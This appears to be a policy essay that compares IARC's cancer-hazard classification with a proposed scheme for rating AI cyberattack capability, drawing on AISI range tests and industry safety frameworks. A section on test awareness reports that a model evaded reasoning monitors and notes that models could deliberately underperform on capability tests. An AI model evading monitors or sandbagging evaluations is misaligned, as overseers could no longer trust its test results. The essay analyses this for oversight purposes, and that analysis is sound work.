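|---|---|---|
| Question | Can aspartame cause cancer? | How much can people safely consume? |
| Evidence on cancer in humans | Limited, from three studies of liver cancer | Not convincing |
| Result | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic | Up to 40 mg a day per kilogram of body weight, as before |

JECFA's number makes the result much easier to use. A 70 kg adult could consume up to 2,800 mg of aspartame a day. A can of diet drink contains perhaps 200 to 300 mg, so this person would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming no aspartame from other food.

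The two findings are quite close, even on the science, though some people took them as a contradiction. A committee could agree with IARC's "limited" rating and still fairly call the evidence unconvincing.

The joint release only partly prevented confusion. Reuters had reported the coming IARC classification two weeks earlier, so people heard that a common sweetener might cause cancer before they heard how much was safe. Publishing two findings together works only if both stay confidential until release, which is difficult when a classification can affect share prices.

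### The argument that hazard classification is outmoded

Toxicologist Alan Boobis and nine colleagues made the best-known case against IARC's approach in a 2016 paper, *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded and serve neither science nor society*. Critics also questioned Boobis's industry connections during the dispute over glyphosate. The argument runs roughly as follows:

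1. Hazard classification dates from the 1970s, when scientists thought that chemicals could be divided into carcinogens and non-carcinogens.
2. Carcinogens in fact differ enormously in potency and in how they cause tumours.
3. A scheme that ignores these differences puts processed meat in the same category as mustard gas.
4. Nobody can manage a danger sensibly without knowing the dose that causes harm and the dose people receive.
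5. Acting on the category alone leads to health scares, needless costs and the loss of useful products.
6. Agencies should therefore replace hazard classification with assessments that combine hazard, potency and exposure.

The first two premises are mostly right. When researchers feed chemicals to rats and mice at very high doses, about half cause tumours, far more than anyone expected in the 1970s. But the criticism fits IARC's current rules less well, because a panel can put an agent in a lower group if it causes tumours in animals through a mechanism that does not operate in people.

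IARC puts bacon and mustard gas in the same group. This is a fault only if the group is supposed to measure danger, and IARC has always said that it doesn't. But the comparison shows that the public will probably misread the scheme, however carefully IARC explains it.

IARC would accept the fourth premise. IARC's *Update on the Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026) explains that the agency's statute covers cancer research but not guidelines, recommendations or policies, which are WHO's job. WHO's job also includes assessing full risks in particular situations.

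The conclusion does not follow, however. The fourth premise shows that hazard classification is not enough for a decision, but a necessary first step can still be worth doing separately. Risk assessments take time and money, so a regulator needs some way to decide which chemicals deserve one. They also cover only particular exposures. JECFA considers people who eat a food additive and leaves out the workers who make it, while IARC considers every route of exposure. Exposures also change over time. A solvent that only one factory uses today may be in household cleaners in ten years, and its hazard classification would still apply.

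Pearce and colleagues defended the Monographs in 2015, a year before Boobis and colleagues published their paper. They described hazard identification as the first step in a process that national agencies complete, and credited the Monographs with major contributions to public health. Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)* (2026) quotes a similar view from David Dorman, a toxicologist who has served on several Working Groups. Dorman accepts that people sometimes misunderstand the Monographs, but says they give countries a starting point for risk assessments.

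The disagreement is largely about whether anyone estimates exposure after a hazard is classified. The EPA normally does so before setting a limit. Under Proposition 65, the duty to warn comes first, and each business must prove that its own product is safe enough. Jurors in a cancer lawsuit may take "probably carcinogenic" to mean that the product probably caused the plaintiff's illness. Schachtman devoted a monograph to the charge that IARC misinforms regulation and litigation.

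This is the strongest part of the case against IARC, but lawmakers and judges could deal with much of it. California could estimate a safe level before requiring a warning, and judges could explain to juries what a classification means. Abolishing the classifications would also take them away from agencies that use them properly. IARC could make a simpler improvement by publishing a rough indication of potency next to the group wherever human studies support one. This would have cleared up most of the confusion over processed meat, though it would not help with an agent like BBzP.

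### The coordination procedure between IARC and WHO

IARC belongs to WHO but has its own members, budget and Governing Council. People often attribute its classifications to WHO as a whole, so WHO can appear to contradict itself. This happened with glyphosate, when IARC and JMPR, the panel on pesticide residues, published seemingly conflicting findings 14 months apart.

In May 2017 the Governing Council and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, both asked for better coordination. IARC drafted a procedure that November, and the Council endorsed an interim version in May 2018. IARC and WHO planned to update it in 2023 and 2024 but did not finish until 2026.

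Under the updated procedure, IARC sends WHO the proposed list of agents for a panel to evaluate before announcing it, and WHO has three weeks to comment. WHO can ask IARC to withdraw an agent if WHO has recently assessed the risk, or is about to, and thinks a hazard evaluation would not add anything, such as new data or other routes of exposure. IARC's director makes the final decision. For agents in food, IARC must also agree on the timing with JECFA or JMPR.

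Under these rules IARC could still have evaluated glyphosate in 2015. Its evaluation covered farmers and other people who spray weedkillers, whom JMPR's assessment left out, so WHO would have struggled to argue that it added nothing. But the two bodies would have had to discuss the timing and might have published closer together.

IARC's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026) also sets out three ways to announce a result.

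| Scenario | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, led by IARC | No special reason for publicity | IARC posts material on its website and social media but does not approach journalists |
| Enhanced, led by IARC | IARC expects media interest or thinks the public needs to know | IARC issues a press release or holds a press conference, after consulting WHO |
| Joint | A WHO risk assessment is ready or imminent | IARC and WHO agree on messages, timing and spokespeople |

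For an enhanced announcement, IARC starts drafting the press release a month before the panel meets and adds the result within seven days of the meeting's end. WHO then has five working days to comment, and IARC treats silence as agreement. IARC's director approves the final text at least two working days before publication. WHO's communications staff have no part in the scientific summary, which the Working Group writes with IARC's scientists.

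WHO staff assigned to a meeting can see the panel's confidential drafts in advance. This should help WHO prepare, but it also lets another organisation see documents that IARC never shows the public.

Under the procedure, IARC should affirm in its announcements, where applicable, that its work is consistent with WHO's risk assessments. This is reasonable if it means that the two bodies answer different questions. But if they interpret the same cancer studies differently, affirming consistency would hide the disagreement.

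### The Governing Council meeting in May 2026

On 28 May, the Governing Council considered IARC's request to endorse the update, according to IARC's *Minutes of the Fourth Meeting* (2026). WHO's representative said that WHO completely agreed with the update, and Belgium, Germany, Norway and South Korea also spoke in support.

Japan and Canada welcomed the update too, although Japan wanted IARC to clarify what "consistency" meant, since IARC and WHO might reach different conclusions. Belgium worried that the detailed communication rules might stop IARC from explaining its findings freely. It also did not want commercial or political sensitivities to obscure a hazard's importance for public health.

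The American representative, Julie Jolles, said that the United States was "not prepared to adopt" the procedure and asked for another year to consider it. She argued that JECFA and similar committees are mainly responsible for food safety, including cancer, and that IARC should not spend money repeating their work. She also thought the procedure failed to separate IARC's scientific work from its public communication, so people might mistake its announcements for findings about risk.

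Jolles's concern about duplication was reasonable, since IARC and JECFA reviewed many of the same aspartame studies within a few weeks of each other. But the new consultation window was meant to catch such overlaps early, so delaying it would not reduce them. Her argument also fit poorly with American policy, because the United States had left WHO only months before it defended the authority of committees that WHO helps to run.

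The chair concluded that the Council could not reach consensus on endorsement. Members instead adopted a resolution that thanked IARC's staff and took note of the progress on the procedure. IARC and WHO had already agreed on the text, so they can probably follow it anyway. But the new version is easier for a government to challenge because, unlike the 2018 version, it lacks the Council's endorsement.

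### American pressure on IARC

American politicians had threatened IARC's funding before. Williams reported in *House committee defoliates NIH funding for WHO program* that the House Appropriations Committee withheld funding in 2018 because of the glyphosate classification. IARC was then receiving about $2 million a year from the United States.

The pressure increased in 2026. The United States left WHO in January. Rubio and Kennedy announced the exit for the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health*. In March the Genetic Literacy Project republished part of a report that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, was cutting ties with IARC. NIH had not announced the decision. According to the report, the decision would probably end IARC's long-running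 collaborations with the National Cancer Institute and other federal agencies.

On 8 June, eleven days after the Council meeting, HHS published a statement that the conclusions of international organisations "should not automatically be treated as definitive in the United States". HHS accused IARC of blurring the line between hazard and risk, confusing the public and advancing "politicized narratives" that often appear in American legal cases. It said American institutions should make American regulatory decisions. CropLife America (2026), which represents pesticide companies, welcomed the statement and confirmed that the State Department issued it jointly with HHS.

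IARC would agree with part of this, since it leaves regulation to governments. But HHS's only example, that IARC was "equating red meat to tobacco products", was wrong, because IARC had put red meat in Group 2A and tobacco in Group 1. Processed meat is also in Group 1, but IARC had explained in 2015 that its risks were very different from tobacco's. HHS had confused certainty with potency, the same mistake it accused IARC of encouraging.

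The statement does not change any law. Proposition 65, a state law, still refers to IARC's list. The federal Hazard Communication Standard, which covers workplace chemicals, has long required manufacturers to state on safety data sheets whether IARC has found an ingredient to be a potential carcinogen. A government that wanted to remove IARC's influence would have to rewrite rules like these.

The statement could have more effect in court. Columbia Gorge News suggests that if judges become less willing to accept IARC's findings, lawyers will find it harder to assemble mass lawsuits. It also calls the government's position surprising, given Kennedy's financial interest in such lawsuits.

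### Membership and money

The United States remained in IARC after leaving WHO because IARC has a separate membership. Five Americans took part in the Council meeting on 28 May, four of them remotely. IARC kept the United States on a six-country working group on its finances for another year (IARC, 2026). IARC's *Agenda* (2026) shows that the Council had a withdrawal by Iran to discuss, not one by the United States. The HHS statement in June announced neither a US withdrawal nor a funding cut.

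IARC had a regular budget of €48.7 million for 2024 and 2025, paid mainly from members' dues. If the United States still contributed about $2 million a year, that would be less than a tenth of the budget. NIH research grants are separate from these dues and have helped to pay for the Monographs for decades. IARC says that the United States has funded the programme at least partly since 1982, and that American institutions and funders have supported more than 110 IARC projects since 2016.

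Losing American scientists might do as much damage as losing the money. About 140 American experts contributed to IARC's evaluations and tumour classifications between 2020 and 2025. University scientists could keep serving on panels, but government scientists might need permission. American agencies also provide many of the records used in INWORKS, the study of nuclear workers, so a complete break could affect the evidence on radiation too.

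IARC was already short of money. Its *Annual Financial Report 2025* puts unpaid dues at €10.2 million at the end of the year, up from €6.5 million a year earlier. Iran alone owed about €4.2 million, according to figures in IARC's *Status of Collection of Assessed Contributions* (2026), and had been falling behind since it joined in 2018. The arrears therefore do not show that the United States has stopped paying. But Iran's dues for 2025 were only about €0.6 million, so most of the increase came from other members.

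IARC's finance working group heard that further cuts would probably mean fewer staff, which could also make it harder to win outside grants. In IARC's *Director's Report* (2026), Elisabete Weiderpass singled out the Monographs as a programme that needs sustained investment.

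## Rating the evidence that an AI system has a dangerous capability

A panel could adapt IARC's method to AI by rating separate streams of evidence and combining the ratings under fixed rules. The scheme below is an illustration that no organisation uses. It covers cyberattacks, which produced a good deal of public evidence in 2026.

An IARC panel always asks whether an agent can cause cancer, and an AI panel would need an equally definite claim to rate. Here the claim is that a system gives people a substantially better chance of breaking into organisations' computer networks than other available tools would. Researchers call this improvement "uplift". The claim concerns a hazard, so it can be true even if the system's safeguards make real break-ins rare.

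### Three streams and four categories

Evidence about people comes from controlled uplift studies and real attacks. In a controlled study, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the AI system or ordinary tools, give everyone the same task in a safe environment, and compare the results. Evidence from real attacks resembles IARC's studies of factory workers. It involves the harm that matters, but the attackers chose their own tools, and those who chose AI may already have been more skilled.

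Tests of the model alone correspond to animal studies. They include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through from start to finish. Testers can repeat both under controlled conditions, but they have to infer what would happen in a real organisation.

Evidence of component skills takes the place of IARC's mechanistic evidence. A complete attack depends on several skills, such as finding unknown software flaws and recovering when a plan fails. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark for another, turning a given flaw into a working exploit. If a model has most of the skills an attack requires, its success on a cyber range is less likely to be due to a quirk of that range.

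| Rating | People | Model alone | Component skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient ("strong" for skills) | Studies or incidents show substantial uplift, and the panel can rule out chance, bias and other explanations with reasonable confidence | The model repeatedly completes the whole task without help, in two independent realistic tests or one exceptionally good one | The model has most of the necessary skills, and some of the evidence comes from real software |
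| Limited | Uplift is a credible explanation, but others remain | The model completes only parts of the task, or the evidence is a single ordinary benchmark | The model has some of the skills, or few tests exist |
| Inadequate | No studies, or none that support a conclusion | The same | The same |

The rules for combining the ratings can be much shorter than IARC's.

| Category | Evidence required |
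|---|---|
| Established | Sufficient evidence about people |
| Probable | Two of these: limited evidence about people, sufficient evidence from the model alone, strong evidence on skills |
| Possible | One of these |
| Not classifiable | None of these |

The rule for "probable" resembles IARC's rule for Group 2A, but omits the condition about people or human cells that kept BBzP in Group 2B. The AI scheme can reasonably omit it because, while a rat is only a substitute for a person, the model tested can be the same one an attacker would use, and only the target is artificial.

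### GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, built a range called Zero Energy to represent the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range had stronger security than an earlier one, The Last Ones, and that AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs and the costs.

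| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are unlikely to be luck. If every run had the same chance of success, that chance would be at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

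"Sufficient" still seems the right rating, because many real organisations have nobody watching their networks around the clock, and attackers sometimes start with a foothold. If the claim were about networks with an active security team, the same test would be only limited evidence.

The evidence on component skills is strong. AISI says both Astra models did "original and experimental security research" on the range, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a real browser and a real operating system and built working exploits for them. Those findings come from OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, and concern the older model. But GPT-6.2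 Astra did at least as well on the range, at less than half the cost, so it has probably kept those skills.

None of these tests involved human attackers, so on their own they provide inadequate evidence about people. GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards has two of the three findings, which puts it in the "probable" category.

OpenAI's own rating sounds more definite. The company placed both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol, at Critical for cybersecurity, and AISI says its results support that. The two ratings are compatible because OpenAI's threshold concerns what the model can do, while "established" also requires evidence that people do better with the model than without it.

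A controlled uplift study could move the model up to "established". Volunteers with no security training would try to get into a test network defended by a security team. Half the volunteers would use the model and half would use ordinary tools. Suppose 10% succeed with ordinary tools and 60% with the model. By the formula used earlier for radiation studies, an 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 11 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would require nearly 700 in each.

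Large uplift is far easier to detect than the effect of a small dose of radiation. Making the test realistic is harder, because a volunteer with one afternoon is a poor substitute for a criminal with several months.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the attacks already under way

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%.

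The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Much of the skill probably comes from general ability in programming and reasoning, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at other tasks.

A single benchmark score is limited evidence from the model alone, with no evidence about people. The British and American tests of the earlier Kimi K3 add little, because a jump from 33% to 81% shows how much a successor can differ. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore "not classifiable" on this evidence, and a model that can barely write a program would be in the same category.

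This result is uncomfortable because Moonshot has also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and alter it. A company could also benefit from keeping its model away from outside testers. IARC's Group 3 has the same weakness, but it matters more for AI models because they improve quickly. The obvious missing study is a run of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Zero Energy. Repeated success would move the model to "possible", and strong evidence on its component skills would then move it to "probable".

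The best evidence about people concerns a broader class of systems. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models, whose weights can be downloaded, or with illegally resold access to other models.

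The NCSC said the tools gave typical attackers no new capability, but it also described "an uplift in capability". The two statements are consistent if uplift means doing familiar things better. The software worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers who lacked the tools, and it cost little to run on a large scale. That counts as uplift under the claim the panel is rating, even if every technique is old.

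The evidence is still limited. The NCSC had no comparison group, and a rise in AI-assisted attacks may partly reflect attackers who switched tools and would have succeeded without AI. The agency also found these attacks noisy and easy to detect, so they may be overrepresented among the attacks that victims notice.

The panel also cannot apply this evidence to every model. The rise began in September, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra or Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so neither model can have started it.

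| System | People | Model alone | Skills | Category | Missing study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, safeguards off | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong | Probable | Controlled uplift study against live defenders |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | Inadequate | Limited | Inadequate | Not classifiable | Repeated runs on a hard range |
| Hacking software with open models, as a class | Limited | Limited | Inadequate | Possible | Comparison of similar attackers with and without the software |

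The class that criminals are already using ranks below a model that AISI tested in a simulation. This can happen when categories are based on strength of evidence, because hacking software used in hundreds of messy incidents may leave weaker proof of uplift than one model in 12 well-documented runs. An official deciding which problem to deal with first would need to look at the incidents as well as the category.

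### What the panel would be rating

A phthalate molecule is the same in every laboratory, but "GPT-6.2 Astra" can refer to several systems with different abilities. A panel would therefore have to specify at least the following about the system it is rating.

| Part of the definition | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | The older model failed on Zero Energy and the newer one succeeded |
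| Further training | GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work | More skill at finding and fixing flaws |
| Safeguards | On for the public, off in AISI's tests | A system that can attack may refuse to |
| Tools and access | No internet on Zero Energy, but some internal access | Can make the task harder or easier |
| Instructions and budget | GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts | AISI thinks more time, computing or different prompts might have helped |

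The safeguards have more than two settings. Through a programme called Daybreak, OpenAI offers approved security workers a version that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a separate model, trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. A rating for the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would not cover either one. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also warns that its results do not apply when safeguards are on.

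IARC has a milder form of this problem, for example in distinguishing pure glyphosate from the weedkillers that contain it. But IARC can define a substance once, whereas a developer can change a model's tools or training after the panel has finished.

The panel could rate the most capable version that a determined attacker could plausibly obtain. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, this probably means the version without safeguards, since attackers may find ways around them or steal the weights. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it means the model after further training on the material that Moonshot removed. The 81% score doesn't measure how cheaply an attacker could do that training, and the panel would learn more from a test that attempts it than from another run of the original benchmark.

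This rule would overstate the danger for most users, who only have the guarded version. The panel could therefore publish a second rating for the system as released to the public. The difference between the two ratings would roughly measure how much depends on the safeguards.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A success proves that a model can do the task under the test conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or stopped too early.

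Even a long run of failures doesn't rule out a substantial success rate. A model that failed 12 times out of 12 could still have a true success rate as high as 22%. That may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again, since at a success rate of 20%, ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success.

Toxicologists deal with a similar problem by giving rats far more of a chemical than people ever consume, so that a weak effect is more likely to appear. Switching off a model's safeguards and giving it a large budget serves the same purpose. But toxicologists can find the highest dose the animals will tolerate, while AI testers have no comparable point at which they know they have tried hard enough.

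The word "floor" can also mislead when applied to attacks on real companies. It is accurate for what a model can do on a range like Zero Energy, where better tools or prompts could only improve the result, but real companies have defenders, and most have larger networks with cloud systems and staff. These differences could make an attack harder or easier, so 12 successes out of 12 on the range do not guarantee any particular success rate outside it.

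Tests also go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range and meant it to stay challenging for some time, but both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. When two models always solve a range, evaluators can use it to compare their ability to break in only by time and cost. The panel would need harder tests to notice the next increase in ability.

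Another difficulty is that a model, unlike a rat in an animal study, may recognise a test and behave differently. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor.

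Test awareness matters much more for low scores than for high ones, because a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills but could not fake a successful break-in. It therefore gives no reason to doubt the Zero Energy successes. It is a reason to doubt tests of safeguards, since a model that recognises the test might behave better than it would in ordinary use.

For these reasons the scheme has no category for systems that lack the capability. An AI panel could adapt IARC's rating "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity" for cases where several teams have tried hard to bring out the capability and failed, but the finding would apply only to the version and tools they tested.

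### Attackers and defenders adapt

Publishing the results of a cyber test may change what attackers and defenders do, whereas publishing a paper on benzene does not change how benzene acts on bone marrow. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded to AISI's findings by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. If they do, the same model will be less dangerous next year. If attackers learn to work more quietly, which the NCSC thinks possible, the noisy software seen today will be a poor guide to later software.

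The evidence from real attacks also arrives late. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, at the start of November, experts had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in attacks that used them. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The two reports cover slightly different things, but a panel that met in early November could easily have rated this evidence too low.

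Adaptation also changes the baseline for measuring uplift. Suppose company A's model greatly improves attackers' chances, and company B then releases an equally capable one. A's model now provides almost no uplift over other available tools, although its capabilities haven't changed. Each company could use the other's model to argue that its own provides little uplift. A panel that accepted both arguments would conclude that neither model was dangerous, even though attackers were much better off than before either existed.

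Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend judging increases in risk against "appropriate base cases". To avoid the problem with A and B, the base case should be a fixed one, such as the tools attackers had on a particular date before models of this kind appeared. The panel could separately report the uplift over current tools, which would better help a regulator decide whether withdrawing one model would make any difference.

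### Counterparts to dose, coefficient and limit

An AI panel could also try to adapt ICRP's calculation to cyberattacks.

| ICRP | Possible counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Number of attacks that people attempt with the system each year | Developers can monitor their own servers, but nobody can count attempts with downloaded models |
| Weighting factors | Adjustments for the target, so that a hospital counts for more than a hobby website | No agreed unit of harm |
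| Risk coefficient | Expected damage per attempt | It changes whenever attackers or defenders improve |
| Dose limit | The most expected damage that society will tolerate from one system in a year | Somebody has to choose the figure and defend it |

The computing power used to train a model is much easier to measure than attempted attacks. The European Union's AI Act places stricter requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training compute is closer to the power rating of an X-ray machine than to a patient's dose. It helps regulators decide which models to inspect, but it is a poor measure of how much harm a particular model does.

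For a model that stays on its developer's servers, the calculation might be:

expected yearly damage = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance of success × damage per success

The figures below are invented to show how the uncertainties combine.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% |
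| Chance of success | 1% | 7% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |

The middle figures give about five successful attacks and $5 million of damage a year. The damage falls to $1,000 with all the low figures and rises to $25 billion with all the high ones. Those extremes are unlikely, because all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. But if each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the combined 90% range is still about $70,000 to $360 million.

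The top of that range is about 5,000 times the bottom. ICRP's critics, by comparison, dispute a factor of two in the coefficient for slow exposure. ICRP also has more than 70 years of data from the atomic bomb survivors, whose bodies respond to radiation much as ours do. An AI panel might have only a few months of data, about a model that its developer has already replaced.

Raman and colleagues similarly conclude that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad plausible range rather than a clear threshold. For instance, a model that caused one disaster every 20 years would probably look harmless in its first year of data.

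A panel could make the calculation easier to challenge by publishing its assumptions, as ICRP does with the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. For example, it might assume that a model succeeds half as often against live defenders as on an undefended range. That figure would be a guess at first. In the next version of its range, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from attacks that start with an existing foothold. Adding a security team to that range would let researchers check the guess directly.

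### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which specify how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. Its example of a risk threshold is that an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

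Other industries already use such figures. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers the yearly risk of death to a member of the public from any one plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A year's exposure at ICRP's public dose limit carries a detriment of about 1 in 17,500, which lies between the two nuclear figures.

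Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A company that commits to a threshold in advance will find it harder to persuade itself later that a profitable model's risk is acceptable. A common threshold would also help companies spend their safety budgets where they prevent the most harm, and leave them free to choose the safeguards.

The main objection is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A company that must keep its estimate below a limit also has an incentive to estimate low. With the invented numbers above, it could halve the predicted damage by assuming that 3.5% of attacks succeed instead of 7%, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. A capability threshold is harder to manipulate this way because another laboratory can repeat the test.

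Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. This is sensible and resembles ICRP's system, in which a radiographer's employer checks a dose in millisieverts and never has to calculate a probability of cancer.

Suppose a government set a limit of $10 million a year in expected damage from one model. The middle estimate of $5 million meets that limit, but the upper estimate of $360 million is 36 times the limit. Raman and colleagues recommend margins of safety for this kind of uncertainty. To be 95% sure of meeting the limit, the developer could make its safeguards 36 times stronger, so that about 1 attempt in 5,000 got past them instead of 1 in 140.

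Testers could check that figure, but not the damage estimate. If they made 15,000 varied attempts and none got through, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 5,000. This assumes that their attempts are typical of real ones. A single inventive attacker could still find a method that works every time, so the developer would have to keep monitoring after release.

Many decisions do not need a limit of this kind. A category is usually enough when the choice is whether to act and the precaution takes little effort or is easy to reverse. A rating of "probable" is enough to justify protecting a model's weights from theft, warning network defenders, or keeping the version without safeguards from the public. Even "possible" could justify a more demanding test. OpenAI did not need an estimate of damage to pause some of its work on GPT-6 Astra in August.

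A limit is needed when someone has to decide how much use to allow. OpenAI must choose how many security workers to admit to Daybreak and how strictly to check them. Each additional user may fix dangerous flaws, but may also misuse the model or have their account stolen. The model's category is the same whether 100 people have access or 100,000, so OpenAI can't use it to decide how many to admit.

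Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer limit how many people use the model or require safeguards. Any limit therefore has to apply to the model's ability before release, such as a maximum success rate on a difficult cyber range after testers have retrained the model for hacking. A mistake would be hard to correct, so the developer has good reason to set that maximum well below the level it thinks society could tolerate.

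## Members, evidence, speed and authority of an AI panel

The companies that build the most capable AI models also write most of the thresholds for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%, but a company that copied the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

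Companies scored especially badly on outside input, and nearly all got zero for seeking outside guidance or public comment on how much risk to accept. No company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Only OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company, described any outside check on whether their safeguards against misuse work, and both kept the right to skip it. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do.

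The scores measure written promises, and companies may do more than they promise. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both Astra models. Anthropic has replaced its framework since the assessment. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Some laws now refer to these frameworks. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. This gives companies some reason to promise little in their frameworks, since they can be fined for breaking those promises.

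The US government has taken a more direct role since June 2026, when an executive order called for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, and the company switched both off worldwide. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports that the order followed a claim that users could bypass one model's safeguards to get help finding software flaws. Anthropic disputed the claim. The department lifted the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had added safeguards.

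Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that officials imposed and reversed this suspension at their own discretion, without a statutory process. An expert panel could at least have published a finding on whether the bypass worked and how much it helped an attacker.

### The two existing panels

Two international panels already review the science of AI, but neither rates individual models. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one and co-chairs the other.

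The British government commissioned Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report, which was announced at a summit in 2023. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the first report. The second panel is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places.

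| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Experts whom the chair chooses | 40 members, serving three years |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members but do not approve findings |
| Final say | The chair, down to the wording | The members, by broad consensus |
| Disagreement | Advisers can add dissenting footnotes or an appendix | No member has to endorse every point |
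| Conflicts of interest | Reports should be open about contributors' interests | Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The UN panel's membership rules would not meet IARC's standards. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. IARC would let such people attend a meeting on their employer's product only as Invited Specialists or Observers. The UN panel covers subjects as broad as farming and education, so a company employee can do less damage there than on a panel that rates the company's own model. Even so, Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of members' interests in the UN panel's first report, and no explanation of how the panel manages those interests.

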